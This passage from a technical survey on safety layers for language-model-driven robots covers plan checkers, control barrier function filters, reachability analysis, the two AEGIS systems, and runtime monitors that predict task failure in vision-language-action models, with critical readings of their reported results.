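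The layer did worst at detecting people coming too close, catching only 24.8% of cases. By design, the monitor ignored this signal except in the setting meant for spaces that robots share with people. If the robot has the wrong setting when someone walks in, the layer does nothing. Raising the detection probability to its maximum everywhere increased overall detection to 96.4%, and no violation then continued unchecked. Qin and colleagues say that this would cause more false alarms in permissive settings, but they did not measure false alarms during execution, so how much autonomy would be lost is unknown. They also acknowledge that there were no wrongful refusals partly because the line between authorised and unauthorised actions was unusually clear in the simulation.

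| Shield | Who tested it | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests allowed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RoboGuard | Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 97.7% | 100% |
| RoboGuard | Obi and colleagues | 61% | 74.7% |
| SafeGate | Obi and colleagues | 100% | 92.8% |
| Governance layer | Qin and colleagues, simulation | 96.2% | 100% |

Only the two middle rows are directly comparable, since they come from the same commands. In the other two, "safe" covers only ten undemanding errands for RoboGuard and requests with the right permissions for the governance layer. All the perfect and near-perfect scores come from the teams that designed the systems. The two rows for RoboGuard differ by more than most of the gaps between systems, so a developer who wants to know how a plan checker will perform in a particular building would have to test it there, with that building's rules and tasks.

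All of these shields also need a plan, or at least a request for a named skill, and a VLA provides neither. Qin and colleagues suggest that the governing layer for a VLA would have to limit the robot's movements directly, for example by capping the gripper's speed or keeping the gripper inside a permitted space.

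## Filters that limit a robot's movement near people and obstacles

A VLA often outputs 15 to 20 small movements a second. A safety filter checks each movement against the positions of nearby people and objects, then passes it on or alters it slightly. At 20 movements a second, the filter has 50 milliseconds for each one, which is too little time to run a large language model. Control barrier functions fit easily into that time. Reachability analysis takes longer but checks several steps ahead.

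### Control barrier functions

An engineer starts by writing a safety function *h(x)*, where *x* is the state, such as the positions of the robot and of whatever it must avoid. The function is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, *h* can be *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance between them in metres.

The control barrier condition makes the filter act before *h* reaches zero, by limiting how fast *h* may shrink:

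$$\dot{h}(x) \geq -\gamma\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which *h* changes and *γ* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The general form replaces *γh* with any suitable increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero. The robot may approach quickly when it has plenty of spare distance, but it must slow down as that distance shrinks, and at the limit it may come no closer. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

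At each step, the filter looks for the allowed command *u* that is closest to the one from the model:

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{model}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x) \geq -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The filter chooses the command closest to the model's that meets the condition, so it changes nothing if the model's command already does. If an arm is moving diagonally towards a vase, the filter removes part of the motion towards the vase and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

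### The price of old information

Suppose a robot is 1.5 m from a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 m away. The spare distance is 1.0 m. With *γ* set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. If the model commands 0.6 m/s, the filter leaves the speed unchanged, but it reduces a command of 1.4 m/s to 1.0 m/s. When the spare distance is down to 0.25 m, the maximum approach speed is 0.25 m/s.

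If the reading of the person's position is half a second old, and the person may have moved at 1.6 m/s since then, they could be 0.8 m closer. That leaves only 0.2 m of guaranteed spare distance, so the speed limit drops to 0.2 m/s, even if the person has not moved. Each additional tenth of a second of delay would lower the limit by another 0.16 m/s.

A person who is walking towards the robot uses up the spare distance too, so the filter has to subtract their speed from the robot's limit:

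| Reading | Person | Spare distance | Robot's speed limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fresh | Standing | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s old | Standing, but may have moved | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s |
| Fresh | Approaching at 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m | −0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s old | Approaching at 1.6 m/s | 0.2 m | −1.4 m/s |

A negative limit means that the robot must back away at that speed or faster. If the person keeps coming, the robot eventually has to retreat almost as fast as they walk. If it has a wall behind it or a top reverse speed of 1.0 m/s, the search will at some point find no command that satisfies the condition, and the robot will need a fallback.

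The calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed as quickly as the filter requires. If the engineer raises *γ* to 2, the first limit in the table becomes 2.0 m/s, but the robot must then brake at 4 m/s² to stay within the limit as it approaches the person. A robot that brakes at 1.6 m/s², like the warehouse robot in Or's example, needs 1.25 m to stop from 2.0 m/s and has only 1.0 m. It would stop 25 cm too close to the person, even though the filter had allowed every command. A filter therefore needs a realistic model of the robot's motion as well as accurate positions.

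Filters can also leave a robot stuck. If a box stands directly between the robot and its goal, the allowed command closest to the original is the same movement at a lower speed. The robot creeps up to the limit and stays there, because searching for the closest command doesn't produce a path around the box.

### Rejecting commands with reachability analysis

The runtime assurance check described earlier simulates one future, in which the robot behaves as its model predicts. Reachability analysis computes all of them, within stated bounds. The reachable set after *k* steps contains every state that the robot could be in, given uncertainty about where it started and how accurately it moves. Each set follows from the one before:

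$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, u_k) + w \;:\; x \in \mathcal{R}_k \text{ and } w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}$$

The function *f* describes how a command *u* changes the state, $\mathcal{R}_0$ is the set of possible starting states, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of possible disturbances. The plan fails if any reachable set touches an obstacle.

If a robot knows its position to within 2 cm and moves 10 cm per step, give or take 1 cm, then after three steps it will be 30 cm further on, give or take 5 cm. The filter will reject the plan if there is a box 33 cm ahead, although the robot would probably stop short of it. The range of possible positions widens with every step, so the filter rejects more safe plans when the robot plans further ahead.

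Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied reachability analysis to a robot that took its speeds and turning rates from GPT-4o. They had no exact model of the robot's motion, so they recorded 600 steps of movement in an empty space and used the data to calculate which positions the robot could reach, deliberately making these sets too large. When GPT-4o's plan could lead to a collision, software adjusted the commands until the sets cleared the obstacles. If it found no safe version within one time step, the robot used the last plan that had passed, which always ended in a stop.

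In simulation, a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, had no collisions in any of the reported conditions, though the team doesn't say how many runs these covered. A filter that looked three steps ahead let the robot pass within 10 cm of obstacles, whereas one that looked a single step ahead needed 50 cm and still allowed some collisions. Looking further ahead took more computing time. The check took 0.04 seconds per time step for a three-step plan with three obstacles, and 0.22 seconds for a ten-step plan with five. GPT-4o was slower still, producing at most 1.5 plans a second. It also tended to tell the robot to stand still, so the team set a minimum speed in the prompt.

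Hafez and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the obstacles don't move and the robot senses all of them instantly. A home or warehouse is unlikely to meet both conditions. In the test on a real vehicle, ten motion-capture cameras tracked the position of a small car called a JetRacer.

Reachability checks also work on coarser decisions. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, such as stopping in the current lane, before an automated car carries them out. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a camera and a small car without one. The language model chooses only a label, such as "proceed" or "hold". Software then computes a reachable set for each robot and approves a movement only if the sets avoid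 all obstacles, stay inside a safe corridor and do not overlap.

The car depends entirely on what the other robot sees, so old information is a constant danger. In Dwedar and colleagues' system, the server discards camera images and position readings whose timestamps don't match. It also enlarges every obstacle by a margin that includes the distance a robot could cover during the delay. Each approved command has an expiry time, after which the robot ignores it. This time has to exceed the system's normal delay, or the robots would discard good commands.

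### The AEGIS of December 2025: a filter on a VLA

Two unrelated systems share the name AEGIS. The earlier one, described in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds a control barrier function to an existing VLA without retraining it. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an add-on layer that restricts any general-purpose robot model to a safe set of actions. But Hu, Liu and their team also had to handle cluttered tables, where geometry alone can't distinguish the cup that the robot should pick up from the milk carton that it should avoid. A filter that keeps the gripper away from every object would prevent it from grasping anything.

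A vision-language model supplies the missing label by taking the instruction and an image and naming the one object most likely to be in the way. A second model finds that object in the image, and depth cameras map it as a cloud of points in space. Software encloses the points in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and encloses the gripper in another. The safety function *h* is the distance between the two ellipsoids. With *γ* set to 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when 5 cm remain. Finding the closest allowed command takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

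Hu, Liu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran 1,600 episodes with the VLA π0.5, with and without the filter:

| Task group | Collision-free, VLA alone | Collision-free, with filter | Completed, VLA alone | Completed, with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
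| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

On average, the filter made the robot both safer and more useful. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the object the robot was looking for. A collision did not end an episode, so some of the completed tasks include one. But at least 36% of the filtered episodes must have been both successful and free of collisions, because the average rates of success and collision avoidance add up to 136%. For the VLA alone, that share can't be above 17%.

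On the long tasks, however, completion fell by eight percentage points. Hu, Liu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could leave the gripper in a position that was rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The VLA then behaved erratically and could not get back to the task. This may explain the drop, since a long task gives the filter more chances to push the robot into unfamiliar positions. The filter made the smallest safe change at each step, but small changes add up, and its mathematics does not keep the robot in states that the VLA can handle.

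The arm still hit something in 31% of episodes, despite a theorem that rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the vision-language model has picked the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The model sometimes chose the wrong object, or the software got its position wrong. The software also discarded the farthest 20% of points to remove stray ones, which could make an obstacle look smaller than it was. The filter did not protect the elbow or forearm, and it would not protect a second obstacle. A later design, *VLPSA* (2026), aims to protect the robot's whole body.

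Robots collided most often with obstacles close to the target, the object to be picked up. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for individual tasks in the Object group, using a version of AEGIS that moves the gripper without turning it. Averaged over four tasks, 91% of episodes were collision-free when the obstacle stood in the gripper's path, but only 58.5% when it stood next to the target. In one task the figures were 100% and 32%.

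English and colleagues propose a method that applies constraints while the VLA is still generating a movement. It kept 84% of the episodes in this group collision-free and completed 86% of tasks, compared with 75% and 80% for AEGIS. It also took about 306 steps per episode, compared with 201 for AEGIS. The original benchmark limited these tasks to 300 steps, and the newer method's average exceeded that limit in four of the eight settings, so part of its success may come from having more time.

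### The AEGIS of August 2026: a margin that depends on age

A vision-language model takes far longer to label a scene than a filter takes to correct a movement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual solution as a fast loop that corrects movements and a slow loop that interprets the scene about once a second. The fast loop uses the last label until a new one arrives, so if someone's hand replaces a box just after the filter receives the label "box", the robot will briefly keep the same distance from the hand as it would from the box.

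The second AEGIS, from a preprint of August 2026, makes the safety margin depend on how old the label is. It runs on a Niryo NED3 Pro, a small, low-cost arm that carries objects across a table, with one fixed camera that also measures depth. Ordinary image processing detects anything new on the table and measures its position and size. Meanwhile, a small vision-language model on a local computer counts the human hands in the image. If it counts any, the system treats the new object as a person and stops the arm; otherwise, the arm may go around it.

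The filter stores the label as a belief *p* between 0 and 1 that the intruder is a person. A new label moves *p* most of the way to 0 or 1. After that, *p* drifts towards a cautious default:

$$p(\tau) = p_c + (p_0 - p_c)\,e^{-\tau/T}$$

Here *τ* is the age of the label, *p₀* the belief just after it arrived, *p_c* the default and *T* a constant that sets the speed of the drift. The belief then determines the distance that the tool must keep from the centre of the intruder:

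$$R = r + d_{object} + v\,t + p(\tau)\,(d_{person} - d_{object}) + b$$

The terms are the intruder's measured radius, the clearance for a harmless object, the distance the intruder could cover at speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, the extra distance for a possible person, and a fixed buffer. A fresh "object" label makes the circle small, so the arm can go around it. The circle grows as the label ages, and if no new label comes, the belief eventually passes a threshold and the arm stops. When an object appears to jump to a new position or change size, the belief resets to the default immediately, because it may be a different object.

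Two simpler rules served as comparisons. One always assumes a person, much as a light curtain in a factory stops a machine whatever crosses it. The other always trusts the latest label, however old it is. On the real arm, with a box in the way, the three rules behaved as the designers expected:

- **Always assume a person:** the arm never moved while the box was there. When the box stayed for a whole run, the arm never delivered its object.
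- **Trust the latest label:** the arm delivered in all six runs, but in one of them the tool ended up inside the area that the camera had marked as occupied.
- **Margin by age (AEGIS):** the tool stayed clear in all three runs and the arm delivered in two. In the third it stopped because the box was too close to the destination.

These numbers are very small. In the one failure, the camera software lost track of the intruder for four control steps, and the arm kept moving as if the table were clear. By the time the software found the intruder again, the tool was inside the intruder's outline, so the age of a label had little to do with the failure. Such dropouts happened in the AEGIS runs too, but the larger margin may have prevented failures, or the dropouts may have come at harmless moments.

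In these runs, AEGIS also had a fixed 12 mm buffer that the other two rules lacked. The designers separated the buffer's effect from the rule's in a simplified simulation with 250 randomised runs per scenario. In one scenario, the intruder changed from an object to a person between two labels. Without a buffer, AEGIS kept its distance from the person significantly more often than the rule that trusts the latest label. When both rules had the buffer, the gap closed. According to the designers, a wider circle keeps the tool beside the intruder for longer, so the tool is more likely to be there when the change happens. The rule that always assumes a person was safest in this scenario, where the intruder soon left and waiting had no downside. When the obstacle stayed put, that rule made no deliveries, whereas AEGIS delivered every time without a collision.

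In the most convincing demonstration, an experimenter alternately put a box and a hand in the arm's path during a single carry. The arm went around the box, deviating from its straight route by 4 to 7 cm. It stopped all six times the hand was in the way and resumed on its own when the hand withdrew.

In an early trial, the arm failed to get around the hand because the software chose a new route after every command, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The tool moved back and forth for 40 commands without making progress, though the same trip took nine commands when the table was clear. The designers fixed this by keeping the arm on one route until the obstacle had moved more than 3 cm.

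### What the August guarantee requires

The designers prove that the tool will keep the full distance from a person under two assumptions. The first is that whenever a person is present and the arm may move, the belief *p* is above some minimum. The second is that the camera's outline contains the whole intruder, that neither the intruder's speed nor the reaction time exceeds its stated limit, and that the arm executes the approved command. The buffer *b* must then make up for whatever the belief leaves out:

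$$b \geq (1 - p_{min})(d_{person} - d_{object})$$

On the real arm, the two distances differed by 48 mm. A confident "object" label lowers the belief that the object is a person to about 4%. If it is in fact a person, the buffer has to supply the other 96% of the difference, or 46 mm, but the buffer was only 12 mm. The designers say the trials ran outside the guarantee, so the theorem does not explain the clearances they measured.

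Two software faults also reduced safety. The system measured a label's age from when the model finished its answer rather than from when the picture was taken, so the margin after an "object" label was slightly too small. If the model's reply contained no readable number, the system recorded zero hands and treated the intruder as an object. The designers report both faults and say the first needed only a one-line fix, which they had not made before the trials.

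The designers chose the distances to fit the table. The 10 cm margin for people that they used in simulation would have left no route, and the arm would have stood still under every rule, so they scaled it down. On the real arm, the filter ran fewer than four times a second in one of the trials. Most of the reaction time came from waiting for the arm to finish its current command, which took about 10,000 times longer than the filter's own calculation. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 48 mm in 0.03 seconds. A margin of this size can help with a hand that rests on the table or moves slowly, but not with one that moves in quickly.

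### How far one camera setup generalises

The rule would transfer easily to another robot because it needs a position, a label and a timestamp, and works the same way whether the commands come from a VLA or a conventional planner. The measured results are much harder to generalize from, since they come from one arm, one table and one camera.

The software converts pixels to positions with a formula that holds only on the surface of the table, so it doesn't apply to a hand held above it. The designers had to refit the formula when they re-aimed the camera. The arm can also block the camera's view of the thing it should avoid. To avoid mistaking the arm for an intruder, the software ignores anything that touches the top edge of the image and anything already in view when the carry began. Either rule could cause it to miss a person.

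The labels have had even less testing. The vision-language model found the hand in all ten pictures that contained one and raised no false alarms in the ten that didn't. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The designers had also used the same twenty pictures to choose the model and the wording of the question, and all the hands belonged to one person in one scene. Because the model counts hands, it doesn't treat a forearm with no hand in view as a person. It also labeled a large black equipment box as safe, even when prompted to flag any foreign object. The geometric part of the filter still keeps the tool away from the box, but only by the distance meant for harmless objects.

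Like its namesake, this AEGIS protects only the tool. Its designers think the whole arm must be protected before the system is used next to people, and they state that the prototype does not implement ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The camera, the timing and the labels are not safety-rated, so nobody has established how often they fail.

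## Monitors that detect when a vision-language-action model is failing

A safety filter can keep a robot arm away from people while the arm fails completely at its task. The gripper might close without grasping anything, move to the sink and open again, and every movement would pass the filter. If the robot had a planner, a program could compare each planned step with its result, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model provides no plan to check.

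*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of vision-language-action models at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors that repeatedly estimate whether the robot's current attempt at a task will fail. A failing attempt tends to start well, so most of it can look like a success. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a carrot in a bowl. It grasps the carrot correctly and fails only when it tries to put it down.

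### What a monitor can watch

Many VLAs output movements in chunks. A model might compute the next 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then compute a new chunk of 16. The unused half of the old chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the new one, so a monitor can compare them without understanding the task. If the old chunk goes left around a box and the new one goes right, the robot may be about to hit the box.

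A monitor can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns images into movements. A probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations, converts them into a failure score. The probe usually runs in less than a millisecond, but engineers need access to the model's internals and, in most designs, recordings of failed runs.

The remaining option is to give a vision-language model the instruction and recent camera images, and ask it whether the robot is making progress. This can catch errors that the other methods may miss, such as a can placed in the wrong basket, but the model can take seconds to answer.

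### How engineers set the alarm threshold

Each method produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must go before the alarm sounds. The usual approach is to record some successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that few of them would have triggered an alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns this into a guarantee. To limit false alarms to a share *δ* of successful runs, engineers sort the peak scores of *n* calibration runs from lowest to highest and use the one in position

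$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. With ten runs, *k* is 11, and there is no eleventh score. Ten runs are too few to guarantee 5%. Even a threshold at the highest of the ten scores allows a false alarm in one successful run in 11.

Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, because even a normal run produces higher scores in its difficult phases:

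$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t$$

*μ* is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, *σ* measures how much those scores vary, and engineers choose *h* to meet the limit on false alarms.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee also assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. It no longer holds when the lighting, the objects or the task changes, which is when a VLA is most likely to fail.

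### Erratic motion and stalled progress

Sentinel, an early monitor of this kind, monitored diffusion policies rather than VLAs. A diffusion policy is a learned controller that produces movements by starting from random ones and removing the noise step by step. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into erratic motion, which a monitor has to detect fast because it can knock things over, and stalling or drifting away from the task, which is less urgent.

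To detect erratic motion, Sentinel samples many possible action chunks at each step, measures how much they disagree with those from the previous step, and adds up the disagreement over the run. To detect stalled progress, it sends GPT-4o the video so far, along with the task, elapsed time and time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. An alarm from either check stops the robot.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the consistency check alone classified 96% of runs correctly. Agia and colleagues also tried detectors that measure how much a scene differs from familiar ones. When the researchers changed the size of the box, these detectors raised an alarm in every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded. An unfamiliar scene is therefore poor evidence of failure, especially for a robot meant to work in new places.

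The consistency check caught only 44% of failures in tests where most failures were stalling or drifting. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The calibration used only ten successful runs, so the 5% guarantee could not apply. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

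Sampling many chunks from a large VLA takes a lot of compute, and simpler measurements of the motion may be enough. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) compared several such measurements on three learned policies in simulation. The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which give the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to score higher.

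| Measurement | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Commands above a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals, where the robot moves back and forth without getting anywhere, predicted failure for all three policies. Speed violations barely predicted it, although Gupta calls speed checks the most common safety mechanism in the software that runs VLAs. ACT failed in 19 of 50 runs, mostly through movements that were physically normal but did not accomplish the task. With Diffusion Policy, runs with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful runs involved larger movements.

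Despite the paper's title, Gupta tested three small policies, each on a single task, and did not test OpenVLA or π0. Each measurement covers a whole run, so the results show that failed runs can be distinguished afterwards, but they don't show whether an alarm would come early enough to help. Speed limits are still useful whether or not speed predicts task failure, because a slower arm hits people less hard.

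### SAFE and Hide-and-Seek

Training a separate monitor for every task would be impractical for a robot that accepts any instruction, so Gu and colleagues looked for a failure signal that different tasks share. When they plotted the activations of the VLA π0-FAST, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the model's activations moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot halfway through.

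SAFE is a small network that computes a failure score from the activations of the VLA's last layer. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on others. Across four combinations of VLA and simulator, its better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The results ranged from 0.73 for OpenVLA to 0.85 for π0. An AUROC of 0.78 means that when a successful run is paired at random with a failed one, the successful run gets the higher failure score about one time in five.

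SAFE was also tested on a real Franka arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. It outperformed the alternatives there, but in the published examples of failed runs, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

Park and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training labels. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part where the robot grasps the carrot correctly. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from a single label per run, but has to work out which moments matter. Training pushes the scores *s* towards

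$$\max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} \;\geq\; \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}} + m$$

where *m* is a fixed margin. The worst moment of a failed run must score clearly higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and the other moments of the failed run are free to score low. The training procedure then finds the point where the score rises most steeply, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

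Park and colleagues tested the monitor on OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, in two simulators and on a real xArm 6. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm) on unseen tasks. The SAFE figures are for its more accurate version.

| VLA and setting | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 77.5% | 83.4% |
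| π0, LIBERO simulator | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 87.8% | 97.2% |

The improvement is consistent, but Park and colleagues averaged their results over permissive thresholds, which allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. A household robot that interrupted one successful run in five would soon be annoying to use. The real-arm tests are also small, with 40 runs on unseen tasks in each category.

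GPT-5.2 marked on video where each failure began, as a reference for timing the alarms. Human raters agreed with about 91% of a sample of these marks. On average, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms before the mark, by 2–8% of the run's length. On OpenVLA's unseen tasks, the more accurate version of SAFE raised its alarms after the mark, by an average of 27% of the run's length. These averages leave out failures that the monitors missed.

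Hide-and-Seek also had higher balanced accuracy than a monitor that used a vision-language model to judge the video (84% compared with 71%). It took 0.001 seconds per step, while the other monitor took 2.3 seconds.

### OpenVLA with part of its view blocked

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used a simpler probe and examined what happens when it triggers warnings. They ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, on five simulated household tasks, 20 times each. With a clear view, it succeeded in 57 of 100 runs. When they covered part of every camera image with a black rectangle and repeated the runs from the same starting positions, it succeeded in 17 of 100.

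The researchers left the model unchanged and recorded activations from three of its 32 layers. Software logged each failure at the first moment the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or at the end of the run if none of these happened. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from the other steps of failed runs. It multiplied each activation by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

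The probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972, meaning it scored a step from just before a failure higher than a step from elsewhere 97% of the time. A comparison method, which checked whether small changes to the image changed the robot's movements, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

The same probe had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of only 0.352. AUPRC averages precision (the share of flagged steps that come just before a failure) over all levels of recall (the share of pre-failure steps that the monitor flags). A random score would get an AUPRC equal to the share of pre-failure steps in the data, which is about 3% in a failed run of 520 steps, a common limit for these tasks. So 0.352 is more than ten times the chance level, but it still implies many false alarms.

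Both figures can be true because pre-failure steps are so rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure, and a threshold catches 26 of them but also flags 5% of the other 970, or about 49. The monitor has separated the two groups well, but only 26 of the 75 flagged steps, about 35%, precede a failure. AUROC does not change with how rare failures are, but precision falls as they become rarer, as in the earlier base-rate example.

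Mahato and Ren then tested the probe, without retraining it, on runs in which the image shifted as if the camera were shaking. AUROC dropped to 0.689 and AUPRC to 0.062. The probe had learned something more general than the black rectangle, but it lost most of its accuracy. They also tried changing the colours of the image, but this caused no failures in 100 runs, so there were none for the probe to detect.

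With a clear view, the layer-16 probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, so 5% of steps exceeded it by construction. A warning began after two such steps in a row and lasted three steps. Warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies that an average run had about 380 steps, 19 of them above the threshold. A threshold based on each run's peak score, as in conformal prediction, would have produced far fewer warnings but missed more failures.

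If each warning pauses a 60-second task for 20 seconds, the task takes

$$60 + 3.32 \times 20 \approx 126 \text{ seconds}$$

which is more than twice as long. To keep the delay below 10% with pauses of that length, engineers would have to cut the number of warnings to 0.3 per run, or about a eleventh of the measured rate. Pauses of five seconds would still add 17 seconds to the task.

The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too optimistic as well. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the score may partly reflect overlap between training and test situations. No person checked the logged failure times. Mahato and Ren claim only that the activations contain a signal that can be found in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

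### VLA-FAIL: learning only from successes

Most probes need recordings of failures, and collecting them can mean letting a robot drop or break things. The recordings may also lack the kind of failure that happens next. VLA-FAIL, which Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, needs no failed runs. It measures how far the model's current activations *f* are from those it produces on its training data:

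$$D^2 = (f - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

The vector *μ* is the average activation on the training data, and the matrix *Σ* describes how the activations vary around it. A deviation counts more in directions where those activations vary little.

VLA-FAIL also compares overlapping chunks of movements, as Sentinel does, but uses only chunks the VLA has already produced. It divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre difference matters more when the robot is slowly inserting a part than when it is sweeping across a table. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The whole procedure adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each call to the VLA.

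Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks and in simulation. On the real tasks, its AUPRC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, compared with 0.18 to 0.98 for Sentinel's consistency check. In simulation, however, Sentinel's check did better than VLA-FAIL with X-VLA. These values can't be compared with the 0.352 from the OpenVLA study, because they are for whole runs, and failed runs are much more common than steps just before a failure.

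The score that compares chunks worked well when the robot made jerky movements, and the score based on activations worked better when it kept repeating a failed action. VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the robot stops smoothly or ignores its instruction, because its activations and movements may both look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases. They also state that VLA-FAIL alone cannot ensure safety when a robot works around people.

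### Whether the warning comes in time

A failure warning is of little use if it comes too late for the robot to recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how often warnings came in time. They ran OpenVLA 500 times in simulation. For failed runs, they let the model retry several times from each saved moment. The point of no return is the moment after which no more than 10% of these new attempts are likely to succeed.

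The probe reads simpler features that a second network extracts from OpenVLA's activations. On runs it had not been trained on, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.71 before the point of no return. The table shows its results at three alarm thresholds.

| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with a warning in time | Median steps left to recover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
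| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

OpenVLA succeeded in about 52 of every 100 runs. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would give timely warnings for about 27 more failures per 100 runs and interrupt about 26 more successful runs. That may be worthwhile if failures have serious consequences. But a monitor that suits today's VLAs could interrupt too many successful runs as the models improve. If the VLA failed in only 5% of runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the lower threshold would give timely warnings for about three more failures per 100 runs and interrupt about 48 more successful runs.

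Rogers and colleagues also point out a flaw in accuracy figures for whole runs. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so late in a run, a program that always predicts failure is nearly always right. This may inflate the results of monitors such as the more accurate version of SAFE, whose score accumulates over time and so rises in any long run.

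A probe called VLA-TuG addresses missed failures as well as false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained it on the part of each failed run before the failure, because activations from afterwards show what a failed run looks like and not what leads up to it. They then looked for thresholds that satisfy

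$$P\left(\text{false alarms} \leq \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \text{early detections} \geq \beta\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where an early detection is an alarm no later than the failure itself. This requires failed runs for calibration as well as successful ones, and sometimes no threshold meets both targets. When the method did find one, both targets held in every test under familiar conditions. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of such tests, depending on the setting. For the competing monitors, the figure was 0–21%.

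### Task failure and danger

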